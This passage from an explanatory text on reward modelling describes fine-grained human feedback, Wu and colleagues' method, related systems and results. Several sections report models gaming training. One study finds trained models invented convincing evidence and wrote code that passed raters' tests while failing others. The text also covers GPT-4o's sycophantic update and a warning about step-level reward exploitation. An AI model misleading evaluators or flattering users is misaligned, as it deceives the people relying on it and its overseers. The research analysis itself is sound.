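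For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from human judgments of similar arguments and one from overall preferences on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest unit tests, which are small automatic checks. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Human raters then judged whether the model's answers from before and after training were correct.

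| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, overall preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong choices more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' own tests even when it failed many tests in the full set.

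Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since raters earned bonuses for correct judgments and spent at least as long on the later answers. The flawed rewards were the likely cause, because the answers improved and misled raters far less often when Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness.

Raters had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for a program, and they might have caught more errors with more time or expertise. But they had to judge only correctness, so they failed to notice the errors rather than deciding that other qualities outweighed them.

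### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, sycophancy became a public problem for ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

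OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a reward made of many weighted signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data.

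Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". To see how this could happen, take an invented example in which the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and two changes to training each add 0.3 points to the flattering answer's score. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.1. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, even though the primary signal itself hasn't changed.

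OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before the release. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy in any of the evaluations it used to approve releases. It released the new version based on the positive user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

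Much of OpenAI's explanation for the shift is its own inference. It calls the explanation an "early assessment" and writes that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It doesn't give the weights or identify the primary signal, and it reports no test in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't check whether that signal was the main cause. OpenAI is a much more authoritative source on what it added to the reward and what it failed to measure.

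GPT-4o's reward combined separate signals rather than coming from one aggregate reward model. If OpenAI is right about the cause, the separate signals didn't prevent the model from becoming sycophantic, because the combined reward could still favour flattery and nobody was tracking sycophancy before launch.

### Tracing a habit to one reward

Separate signals did help OpenAI find the source of a less serious fault. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use grew further with GPT-5.4.

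The first clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

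Mentions of goblins also rose without the Nerdy personality's instructions, by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own outputs may have reinforced the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also tended to mention goblins.

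An audit of a single overall score could have shown that training favoured mentions of goblins. With separate signals, OpenAI could also see which reward to remove. But the audit began only after users complained about the model's manner and a safety researcher asked for goblins to be included. Goblins are also unusually easy to search for. No particular word identifies a false claim or an undeserved compliment, so the same comparison would first need a reliable way to find examples.

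### Did raters miss the failure, or did something outweigh it?

Raters in Wen and colleagues' study approved wrong answers because they didn't notice the errors, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. By OpenAI's account, the primary signal in the GPT-4o episode still counted against sycophancy, but other changes outweighed it. Something similar can happen in the preferences that Sharma and colleagues analysed, where truthfulness made a response more likely to be preferred, but a combination of other appealing features could outweigh it.

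Some of the evidence fits two explanations. Chatbot Arena's voters may not have noticed that a moral claim was invalid, or they may have noticed and liked the answer anyway.

Fine-grained feedback is a more direct remedy when raters notice a fault but it counts too little in their overall preference. A rater who prefers an answer despite a false sentence can mark that sentence, and the developer can then give accuracy more weight. This doesn't work if the rater believes the sentence, because they won't know to mark it.

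The checklist's effect on overall ratings suggests that asking about one type of error at a time may still help by directing raters' attention. However, the crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors had been asked specifically about factual errors and told to look things up. Wen and colleagues asked only whether each answer as a whole was correct, and they leave open whether fine-grained feedback would make raters harder to mislead.

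## How does fine-grained feedback replace the single score?

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues asked annotators to mark individual errors by type, then trained a separate reward model to detect each type. They still trained the language model with PPO, but placed rewards from these models at several points in a response instead of only at its end.

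### What the annotators mark

The main task was to answer a question using a handful of Wikipedia passages. The questions came from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions whose human-written answers average about 65 words. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model that was small even in 2023, on 1,000 of these answers. This starting model then answered about 2,800 more training questions, once each, and 15 workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk annotated its answers.

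A worker first highlights each error in the shortest possible span of text and labels it. Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text counts as a relevance error, which a worker can usually spot without the passages. Text that contradicts the passages or can't be verified from them counts as a factual error. "Factual" here means faithful to the passages, so a true statement they don't support is still an error unless it is common sense, while a false statement copied from them is acceptable.

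The third type, missing information, has no location in the answer, so workers marked it for the whole response and pointed to the passage sentences the answer should have used. They also saw a human-written reference answer, which helped define how much background a complete answer needed. Finally, they fixed everything they had marked, changing the model's answer as little as possible.

Relevance and factual errors can't overlap. If a claim is both irrelevant and false, the worker marks it as irrelevant and doesn't check the facts. This saves effort on text that should be deleted anyway, but the labels therefore undercount false statements. Of the highlighted errors, 76% were relevance errors and 24% were factual. Workers marked 75% of the answers as incomplete.

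The annotation took about six minutes per question. The same workers also compared four answers with each other to provide data for an ordinary aggregate reward model, and this took the same amount of time. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

### Why the rewards come at different densities

Two workers independently annotated 300 of the answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the highlighted words themselves would have made inconsistent training labels. They agreed much more often about larger units:

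| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does this sub-sentence contain a relevance error? | 83% |
| Does this sentence contain a factual error? | 92% |
| Is this answer complete? | 85% |

Wu and colleagues set each reward's density, or how often it occurs, by the unit of text it scores. There is one relevance reward per sub-sentence, one factuality reward per sentence and one completeness reward per response. A sub-sentence is a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons, so a program can find the boundaries.

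Some of the agreement would occur by chance. If two workers each called a random 75% of answers incomplete, they would agree on 62.5% of all answers. The observed 85% is clearly higher, but workers still disagreed on roughly one answer in seven.

### The three reward models

All three reward models start from Longformer, a language model that reads long texts but doesn't write any. They differ in what they read and how they learn:

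| | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Question and answer | Question, passages and answer | Question, passages and answer |
| Unit scored | Sub-sentence | Sentence | Whole response |
| Training data | 15,438 sub-sentences, 48% with an error | 5,011 sentences, 32% with an error | 6,821 pairs of answers |
| Loss | Classification | Classification | Pairwise |
| Reward | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | Any number |

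The relevance model receives the answer with a separator before each sub-sentence. At each separator, it predicts whether the next sub-sentence has an error. The correct label is "has error" if any highlighted relevance error overlaps the sub-sentence. Wu and colleagues first removed highlights shorter than five words, because most of these contained little information or came from very strict workers. The classification loss penalises the model for giving a low probability to the correct label. During policy training, a prediction of "no error" gives a reward of +1 and "has error" gives −1, regardless of the model's confidence.

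The factuality model works the same way on whole sentences. Its training data excludes sentences that contain only a relevance error, because the workers didn't check the highlighted text for factual errors, so a "no error" label might be wrong.

Completeness takes more steps because the workers' marks don't directly say which of two answers is more complete. A program takes each sub-sentence of a worker's corrected answer and finds the passage sentence that shares the most words with it. This gives a set $S$ of passage sentences that a complete answer should draw on. The researchers then sampled four answers to the same question from the starting model and matched each one to the passages in the same way, which gives a set $S'$ for each answer. The completeness score is the share of $S$ that the answer covers:

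$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{|S' \cap S|}{|S|}$$

If $S$ contains five sentences, an answer that uses three of them scores 0.6 and one that uses two scores 0.4, so the first is labeled better. The researchers dropped ties and trained the completeness model on the remaining pairs with the same loss as an aggregate reward model. No person compared these answers directly, so the labels depend on the automatic matching. The researchers checked 50 matches by hand and found more than 90% correct.

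Like an aggregate reward model, the completeness model learns only from differences between scores. An output of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean an answer is 20% complete, although the combined reward adds this number to the +1s and −1s.

### The combined reward

In policy training, the policy writes a whole answer, the three reward models score it, and each score goes to the last token of the segment it covers. The reward for token $t$ is

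$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $k$ is the error type, $L_k$ is the number of segments that reward model $k$ scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a token in the middle of a segment gets no score. $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that model $k$ gives segment $j$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The last term is the usual drift penalty, applied to each token, where $a_t$ is the token, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before that token, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model.

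The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the policy answers the earlier question about tides with "The Moon raises a bulge of water on the near side, and a second bulge forms on the far side. Tidal power stations only work at night." The first sentence has two sub-sentences and no errors. The second has one sub-sentence, which the reward models judge both irrelevant and false. If completeness scores 0.2, the rewards before the drift penalty are:

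| | First sub-sentence | Second sub-sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance × 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Factuality × 0.5 | | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Completeness × 0.3 | | | +0.06 |
| Reward at the end of the segment | +0.30 | +0.80 | −0.74 |

The total is 0.36. An aggregate reward model would give one number at the last token and zero everywhere else.

The position of the rewards matters because PPO credits each token only with rewards that arrive at that token or later. In the simplest case, where the value model predicts zero everywhere and later rewards count in full, tokens in the three segments get credits of 0.36, 0.06 and −0.74. The negative credit discourages the sentence about power stations. If the same total of 0.36 arrived as a single reward at the end, every token would get 0.36, including those in the false sentence.

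In practice, later rewards count for less. Wu and colleagues used a setting of 0.95 per token for the fine-grained rewards, so the credit from an unexpected reward halves about every 14 tokens if there is no other discounting. For the aggregate reward, their search for good settings led to 0.99, so the credit halves only every 69 tokens. The slower decay suits a reward given at the end of the answer, because the credit has to reach much earlier tokens. The drift penalty $\beta$ also differed, at 0.3 for the fine-grained rewards and 0.2 for the aggregate reward.

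The relevance and factuality models scored the power-station sentence separately, so both could penalise it. An annotator could have marked it only as irrelevant. Training skipped sentences marked this way, so the factuality model has to score them based on what it learned from other sentences.

### What the weights reward

Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and tried values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two weights. They chose 0.3 for both because that value balanced the three reward models and let all three rewards rise during training. The weights reflect what trained well, not how much readers mind an irrelevant clause compared with a false one.

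How often each type of reward is given also affects how much it counts. Relevance has a smaller weight than factuality (0.3 versus 0.5), but the policy can earn it several times in a sentence. In an error-free sentence with two sub-sentences, relevance contributes 0.6 and factuality 0.5. Completeness counts only once per answer.

The formula can also reward extra text, which Wu and colleagues don't point out. Every error-free segment adds a positive reward, so extra text raises the total on average when the reward model classifies it as error-free more than half the time. In the training labels, 52% of sub-sentences and 68% of sentences had no error. At those rates, an extra sub-sentence adds an average of about 0.01 for relevance, and an extra sentence adds about 0.18 for factuality. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas adds 0.2, because +0.5 for factuality outweighs −0.3 for relevance.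 Even an extra comma can raise the reward by splitting one relevant sub-sentence into two, which adds another 0.3.

Some parts of the method limit this incentive. The relevance model can penalise padding, the drift penalty is usually a little larger for longer answers, and answers can't exceed 200 tokens. Giving 0 instead of +1 for an error-free segment would remove the bonus for length, but then extra text could increase the reward only through completeness, not through relevance or factuality.

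### Rewarding each sentence for the change it causes

Wu and colleagues also tested feedback density alone, on a task with one type of error. GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The team scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an existing tool trained on millions of human judgments, and collected no new human feedback.

The single-reward version gives 1 minus the toxicity of the whole output at the end. The fine-grained version scores the text again after each sentence, and rewards sentence $j$ for the change in toxicity:

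$$R(j) = \text{Tox}(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - \text{Tox}(y_1 \ldots y_j)$$

Suppose toxicity is 0 before the first sentence, 0.1 after it, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, so the largest penalty falls on the second sentence, where the toxic content appears. The third sentence gets a small reward because it lowers the toxicity of the whole text.

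The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, leaving the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity. The total here is −0.6, while the single reward would be 0.4. The two differ by 1 for every output as long as empty text scores 0, so both versions rank complete outputs identically. The rewards differ only in when they arrive, which makes this a cleaner test of more frequent rewards than the question-answering task, where the reward models changed too. However, the team chose a different drift penalty and discount for each version so that both would produce similarly fluent text.

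An extra sentence that leaves toxicity unchanged gets zero reward, so this formula, unlike the one for question answering, gives no bonus for length. But the tool has to score the text once per sentence, and Wu and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation. For question answering, the three reward models added only about 1% to training time.

### Earlier systems with separate scores

Researchers had already separated rewards by type of error or by location. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) separated them by type of error for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. The team wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters saw one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. The team trained a single reward model to take a conversation and any one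 of the rules and estimate the probability that the chatbot had broken that rule.

For training, Glaese and colleagues averaged the 23 rule scores, put this average and the overall preference score on a similar scale, and added the two together with automatic rewards for valid and concise replies. The policy received the total only at the end of each reply. When trained on preferences alone, the policy produced replies that people preferred far more often, but it also broke the rules more often. Adding the rule reward reduced the violations, as did including adversarial conversations in training.

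Sparrow did no better than the baselines on five rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The team suspected this was partly because there was too little training data for these rules. They also said their list of rules was incomplete and would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

*Llama 2* (2023), published a month after Wu and colleagues' paper, describes how Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two qualities sometimes conflict and a single model might struggle to judge both. On Meta's safety data, the safety model predicted people's choices with 64.5% accuracy, slightly better than the helpfulness model's 62.8%. The gap was larger on the helpfulness data, where the helpfulness model reached 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%.

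Meta rewarded the policy with only one of the two scores for each answer. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. On an untagged prompt, an answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety therefore got 0.10 before rescaling, while the same answer with a safety score of 0.20 got 0.9. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule enforces a minimum safety score, but only when the safety model detects the problem. At the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers.

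Work on mathematics instead separated rewards by location in the solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared checking each step with checking only the final answer. Annotators marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, but no record of the kind of mistake.

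Feedback on final answers and feedback on individual steps led to similar rates of wrong final answers. Uesato and colleagues also looked for faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer, since checking only the final answer misses them. The best policy they trained directly on final answers, without example solutions, had at least one faulty step in 12.4% of these cases, compared with 3.8% for the best policy trained on step labels. These figures are noisy because raters often disagreed about whether a step was wrong.

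Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers made predictions that agreed more closely with the step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Training against it reduced the 12.4% to 5.5%. Fine-grained rewards therefore don't always require fine-grained human labels, though Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset of grade-school problems.

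Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI continued this line of research in 2023, and Wu and colleagues describe their own dense rewards as similar to OpenAI's step-by-step ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes a version in which each step's reward is the estimated probability that the step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of those probabilities. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 0.60, and an eleventh lowers it to 0.57. Unlike Wu and colleagues' sum, which can rise with another sentence, this product can't rise when the policy adds another step.

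According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most research on step-level reward models still focuses on formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct. The paper extends the approach to answers based on retrieved documents, where the text must also support each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step-level scores can exploit systematic flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better.

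## What did the first experiments with fine-grained feedback show?

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* reports two experiments from 2023, one on toxic text with GPT-2 large and one on question answering with T5-large. Both models were small even then. Fine-grained rewards reduced the errors they targeted in both experiments, but it is much less clear that people preferred the resulting answers overall.

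### Less toxic text from the same total reward

The prompts for the toxicity experiment came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence-length prompts from the web. Continuations were limited to 48 tokens, a few sentences at most. In testing, each policy generated four continuations per prompt, and Wu and colleagues took the highest toxicity score for each prompt and averaged these scores over all prompts. They estimated fluency by perplexity, which measures how badly another language model (here GPT-2 XL) predicts the text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

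| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward per continuation | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

A single reward per continuation cut toxicity by 32%, while sentence-level rewards cut it by 58%. Sentence-level rewards also reduced toxicity faster during training and left perplexity almost unchanged. The text was about as varied as before, so the low perplexity doesn't come from repetition. GeDi and DExperts, earlier methods that steer a model's word choice during generation, made the text much less fluent.

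The two versions used different drift penalties, 0.1 for sentence-level rewards and 0.3 for the single reward. In the team's tuning runs, a stronger penalty made the text more fluent but also more toxic. The weaker penalty could therefore partly explain why sentence-level rewards produced less toxic text. But it should also have made that text less fluent, and the text was more fluent. The timing of the rewards is a better explanation, since both versions rank complete outputs identically.

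Perspective, the tool that supplied the rewards, also scored the test outputs. Nobody checked whether people found the text less offensive, so some of the gain could come from toxic text that Perspective fails to recognise. The experiment is good evidence that more frequent rewards help a policy reach a given target. But it covered only one type of error, so it can't show whether separate rewards stop one quality from falling while another rises.

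### Preference training made the answers less relevant

The question-answering experiment did test this, by comparing four models. Wu and colleagues split their questions into 3,853 for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The starting model was trained on 1,000 human-written answers, and a fully supervised model was trained on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. The other two were copies of the starting model trained further with PPO, one using an aggregate reward model and the other using the three fine-grained reward models.

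Workers then marked errors in each model's answers to 200 random test questions. Preference training had greatly reduced factual errors, but it had also made answers more irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent than those of the starting model, a failure that a single score hides. Relevance got worse even though the workers who supplied the preferences had been told to consider every error they could find.

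The fine-grained policy made fewer factual errors than any of the other three models, and fewer relevance errors than the starting model or the preference-trained one. The reward models gave a similar picture when they scored answers to all 948 test questions:

| | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
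| Fully supervised | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| Preference training | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained training | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

By these scores, fine-grained training improved factuality about twice as much as preference training did, but it only kept relevance where it had started, while preference training made relevance worse. Wu and colleagues likewise report little or no improvement in relevance in the human ratings. The reward model still detected a relevance error in almost half of the fine-grained policy's sub-sentences.

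These scores are biased toward the fine-grained policy, because it was trained against the same reward models that produced them. The human ratings are stronger evidence, although they came from the same workers whose labels were used to train the reward models, and they covered the same categories.

When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, for example, the starting model correctly named Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, but wrote that Meighen held office from 1920 to 1926. He lost office in December 1921 and returned for a few months in 1926. The preference-trained policy got these dates right, but added a sentence about when Meighen had led the Conservative Party. The fine-grained policy also got the dates right and left that sentence out.

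Wu and colleagues don't report whether people preferred the preference-trained policy's answers overall to the starting model's, so the loss of relevance may have been an acceptable tradeoff rather than reward hacking. But a developer watching only the aggregate reward wouldn't have known about the tradeoff.

ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how much an answer's wording overlaps with a human-written one, would not have revealed it either. All four models scored between 49.0 and 49.9.

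### Did people prefer the fine-grained answers?

To evaluate completeness, workers compared two answers to the same question instead of marking errors. They also compared the overall quality of answers from the fine-grained and preference-trained policies.

| Comparison | Fine-grained better | Tie | Other model better | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, against starting model | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% | 0.01 |
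| Completeness, against fully supervised | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% | 0.31 |
| Completeness, against preference training | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% | 0.01 |
| Overall quality, against preference training | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% | 0.29 |

The p-values are the writer's calculation, not the paper's. They come from a two-sided sign test, which drops ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The calculation assumes that each comparison covered all 200 questions, with one independent verdict per question. Under these assumptions, the fine-grained policy beat the preference-trained one by 39 to 19 on completeness, a split that a fair coin would rarely produce. On overall quality it won by 61 to 49, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

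The lead in overall quality could therefore easily be due to chance, or it could be real but too small to detect with 200 questions. If the true split among untied votes is about 55 to 45, as observed, an experiment would need roughly 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than the whole test set contains. The claim that the fine-grained policy gave more complete answers than the fully supervised model is equally uncertain.

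Even a tie on overall quality would be a decent result for fine-grained training, because the preference-trained policy had trained on exactly this kind of overall judgment. In 71% of the completeness comparisons, though, workers saw no difference between the two policies' answers.

The sign test accounts for chance differences between questions but not between training runs. The answers came from three runs of each method, and a fourth run might have given somewhat different results.

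### How accurate were the reward models?

The preference-trained policy may have done badly partly because its aggregate reward model was poor. On the development set, that model correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 57.2% of the time, compared with 70% for OpenAI's reward models with new labelers.

The three fine-grained reward models had higher accuracies, but they were doing different jobs:

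| Reward model | What it predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy of a simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether a sub-sentence has an error | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Factuality | Whether a sentence has an error | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness | Which of two answers covers more | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | Which of two answers a worker preferred | 57.2% | 50% |

For relevance and factuality, the simple guess is always "no error", and the last column estimates its accuracy from the shares of error-free text in the training labels. Factuality has the highest accuracy in the table, but this is only about 10 points above the simple guess, compared with about 18 for relevance.

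Completeness looks like the closest match to overall preference because both models choose between two answers, but their labels came from different sources. A program produced the completeness labels by matching sentences to the passages, so the 70.9% measures agreement with that program. People made the overall choices, which are less consistent and so harder to predict. Wu and colleagues see the gap in accuracy as support for their view that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one type of fault. They may well be right, but their four accuracy figures can't show how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the question and how much from the way the labels were produced.

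The team also looked at 20 mistakes by each of the relevance and factuality models. The relevance model had trouble deciding whether background information was relevant, but it rarely rejected a direct answer to the question. The factuality model often went wrong on sentences that paraphrased a passage heavily instead of copying it. It did better on direct answers, which contained more than 80% of the factual errors that people marked. In these errors, the policy had invented something or taken the wrong name from a passage, and the factuality model caught more than 80% of them.

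### Removing one reward model at a time

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with one of the three reward models missing. The scores below are for the development questions, and the length is probably in tokens, though the paper doesn't give a unit.

| | No relevance error | No factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
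| All three reward models | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

In each case, the reward model left out of training still scored the answers, so its column shows how the quality it measures changed without that reward. Relevance and factuality ended well below their starting levels. Completeness ended slightly above its starting level, though lower than with all three rewards.

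The policy without a relevance reward copied long stretches of the passages. One question was how much it would cost to raise the Costa Concordia, the cruise ship that sank off Italy in 2012. This policy recounted the accident and the salvage, and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. The policy without a factuality reward wrote only that raising the ship cost about $2 billion, in a single sentence, but according to the passage that sum also covers victims' compensation, towing and scrapping. The policy without a completeness reward gave the correct total, but it began with the date a sister ship entered the fleet and didn't explain what the disaster was.

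Removing the relevance reward also showed how strongly the factuality reward can favour longer answers. Without the relevance reward, the share of error-free sentences fell from 82.5% to 77.1%, yet the policy received roughly 47% more factuality reward per answer than the policy with all three rewards, assuming sentences were about equally long in both cases. When all three rewards were used, the relevance reward limited this effect, and answers were only about 5% longer than the starting model's.

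Ordinary preference training reduced the share of relevant sub-sentences by about 3 points on the test questions. Leaving relevance out of the fine-grained reward reduced it by more than 26 points on the development questions. A developer who forgets an important quality may do more damage with fine-grained rewards than with an overall score, because only a reward model that gives an overall score can still learn about that quality from people's choices.

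### Relevance against completeness

Even with all three rewards in place, relevance and completeness traded off against each other. The relevance reward rose quickly for the first 250 training steps and then began to fall, while completeness fell at first and then rose. The two later reached a balance. Factuality improved throughout. An answer limited to what the question strictly needs avoids irrelevance but may leave out useful background, which makes it incomplete. The reward models' judgments often differed from people's about where background information stops being useful.

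A small change in one weight was enough to shift the balance. The team kept the weights for factuality and completeness fixed and tried three weights for relevance:

| Relevance weight | No relevance error | No factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 (main experiment) | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

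Wu and colleagues present adjusting the reward weights as a way to customise a model, since some users want short answers and others want detail. In 24 of the 30 random examples they read, the answers differed as the scores suggested. But a relevance weight of 0.4 left completeness below the starting model's score of −0.053, and a weight of 0.2 left relevance below its starting score of 51.3%. The separate scores show these declines clearly, but they don't determine which balance is right.

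Factuality rose as the relevance weight fell, even though the factuality weight stayed the same. This is likely because a policy with less incentive to be brief copies more text from the passages, and a copied sentence counts as factual by definition. The 86.0% factuality at the lowest relevance weight is therefore better evidence that the policy copies faithfully than that it can avoid false statements in its own words.

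### Annotation costs

Marking errors gave more detailed feedback than comparing answers and took workers no longer. The team paid an average of $1.65 per question for either task. At six minutes per question, feedback on the roughly 2,850 training questions comes to about 285 hours and $4,700.

The time saved over training only on human-written answers is larger. At 15 minutes per answer, writing the fully supervised model's training answers took about 960 hours. The fine-grained policy took about 535 hours, with 250 spent writing the 1,000 answers that trained its starting model and 285 spent on feedback. It still made fewer factual errors than the fully supervised model.

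These estimates don't include the time spent writing the reference answers shown to annotators, which took 15 minutes each. Wu and colleagues provided them so that workers would interpret ambiguous questions as the people who wrote the supervised answers did. They say annotators shouldn't need reference answers in practice, but they don't report how long the task takes without them. The team also reviewed about 70 qualification tests by hand to find its 15 workers. A new task would require choosing error types and deciding how often to give each reward, which the researchers acknowledge takes considerable effort.

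### What caused the improvement?

Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-grained training did better because its signals were more specific and more localised. In their question-answering experiments, they changed both at once, along with the reward models' training labels, the drift penalty and the discount.

A useful control would have been a policy that received the sum of the three fine-grained scores at the end of the answer. Any advantage over the aggregate reward would then have come from using separate error types, and any further gain from placing the rewards within the answer would have come from density. The toxicity experiment makes it plausible that density helped, but it used a different task and model, so it can't show how much density contributed here. The team released its question-answering data, which later researchers have used for further tests.

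The human evaluation also gives little information about faults outside the three categories. For example, in an informal comparison, ChatGPT was asked when the Rams, an American football team, went to St. Louis, and it replied in one sentence that they moved in 1995. The fine-grained policy first explained what the Rams are and described their founding in Cleveland in 1936, reaching St. Louis only in its fourth sentence. ChatGPT scored only 40.9 on ROUGE over the whole test set, and Wu and colleagues found its answers mostly concise and factual but lacking the background needed to clear up ambiguous questions.

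Many people who want to know a date would prefer ChatGPT's answer. The relevance reward can penalise unnecessary background, but none of the three rewards depends on whether an answer starts with the requested information. In the main evaluation, failing to do so could have counted against an answer only in the overall comparison. Workers made that comparison without a list of categories, and the fine-grained policy's lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

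## Does the advantage hold in later and better-controlled tests?

Later researchers tested fine-grained feedback on images, on single tokens and on longer lists of qualities, with mixed results. A convincing test compares fine-grained feedback with a single-score method that had the same data or budget, measures each sub-objective separately, and uses evaluators independent of the training reward. The 2023 question-answering experiment gave both methods equal annotation time and measured three sub-objectives separately, but its evaluators were the same workers whose labels trained the reward models.

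### More detailed labels, worse predictions

Generated images have the same problem as long answers, because an image can look beautiful and still leave out half of what the prompt describes. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* whether a reward model predicts people's overall ratings of images better if it first learns to judge separate attributes.

The researchers used about 5,000 pictures that the image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had made from over 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each picture from 1 to 4 for use as a phone background, on a T-shirt or in a slide deck, and the researchers averaged these ratings. The attribute labels came from other models. PaLI, a Google model that takes both images and text as input, labeled eight qualities, such as whether a picture was distorted, photorealistic or funny. Another automatic tool checked whether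 the picture matched the objects, adjectives, actions and relations in the prompt.

The team then compared two kinds of reward model. The coarse one predicted the overall rating directly from the picture and prompt. The fine-grained one first predicted up to 12 attributes, then combined these predictions in a weighted sum. This design is called a "concept bottleneck" because the final step receives nothing about the picture except the attribute predictions.

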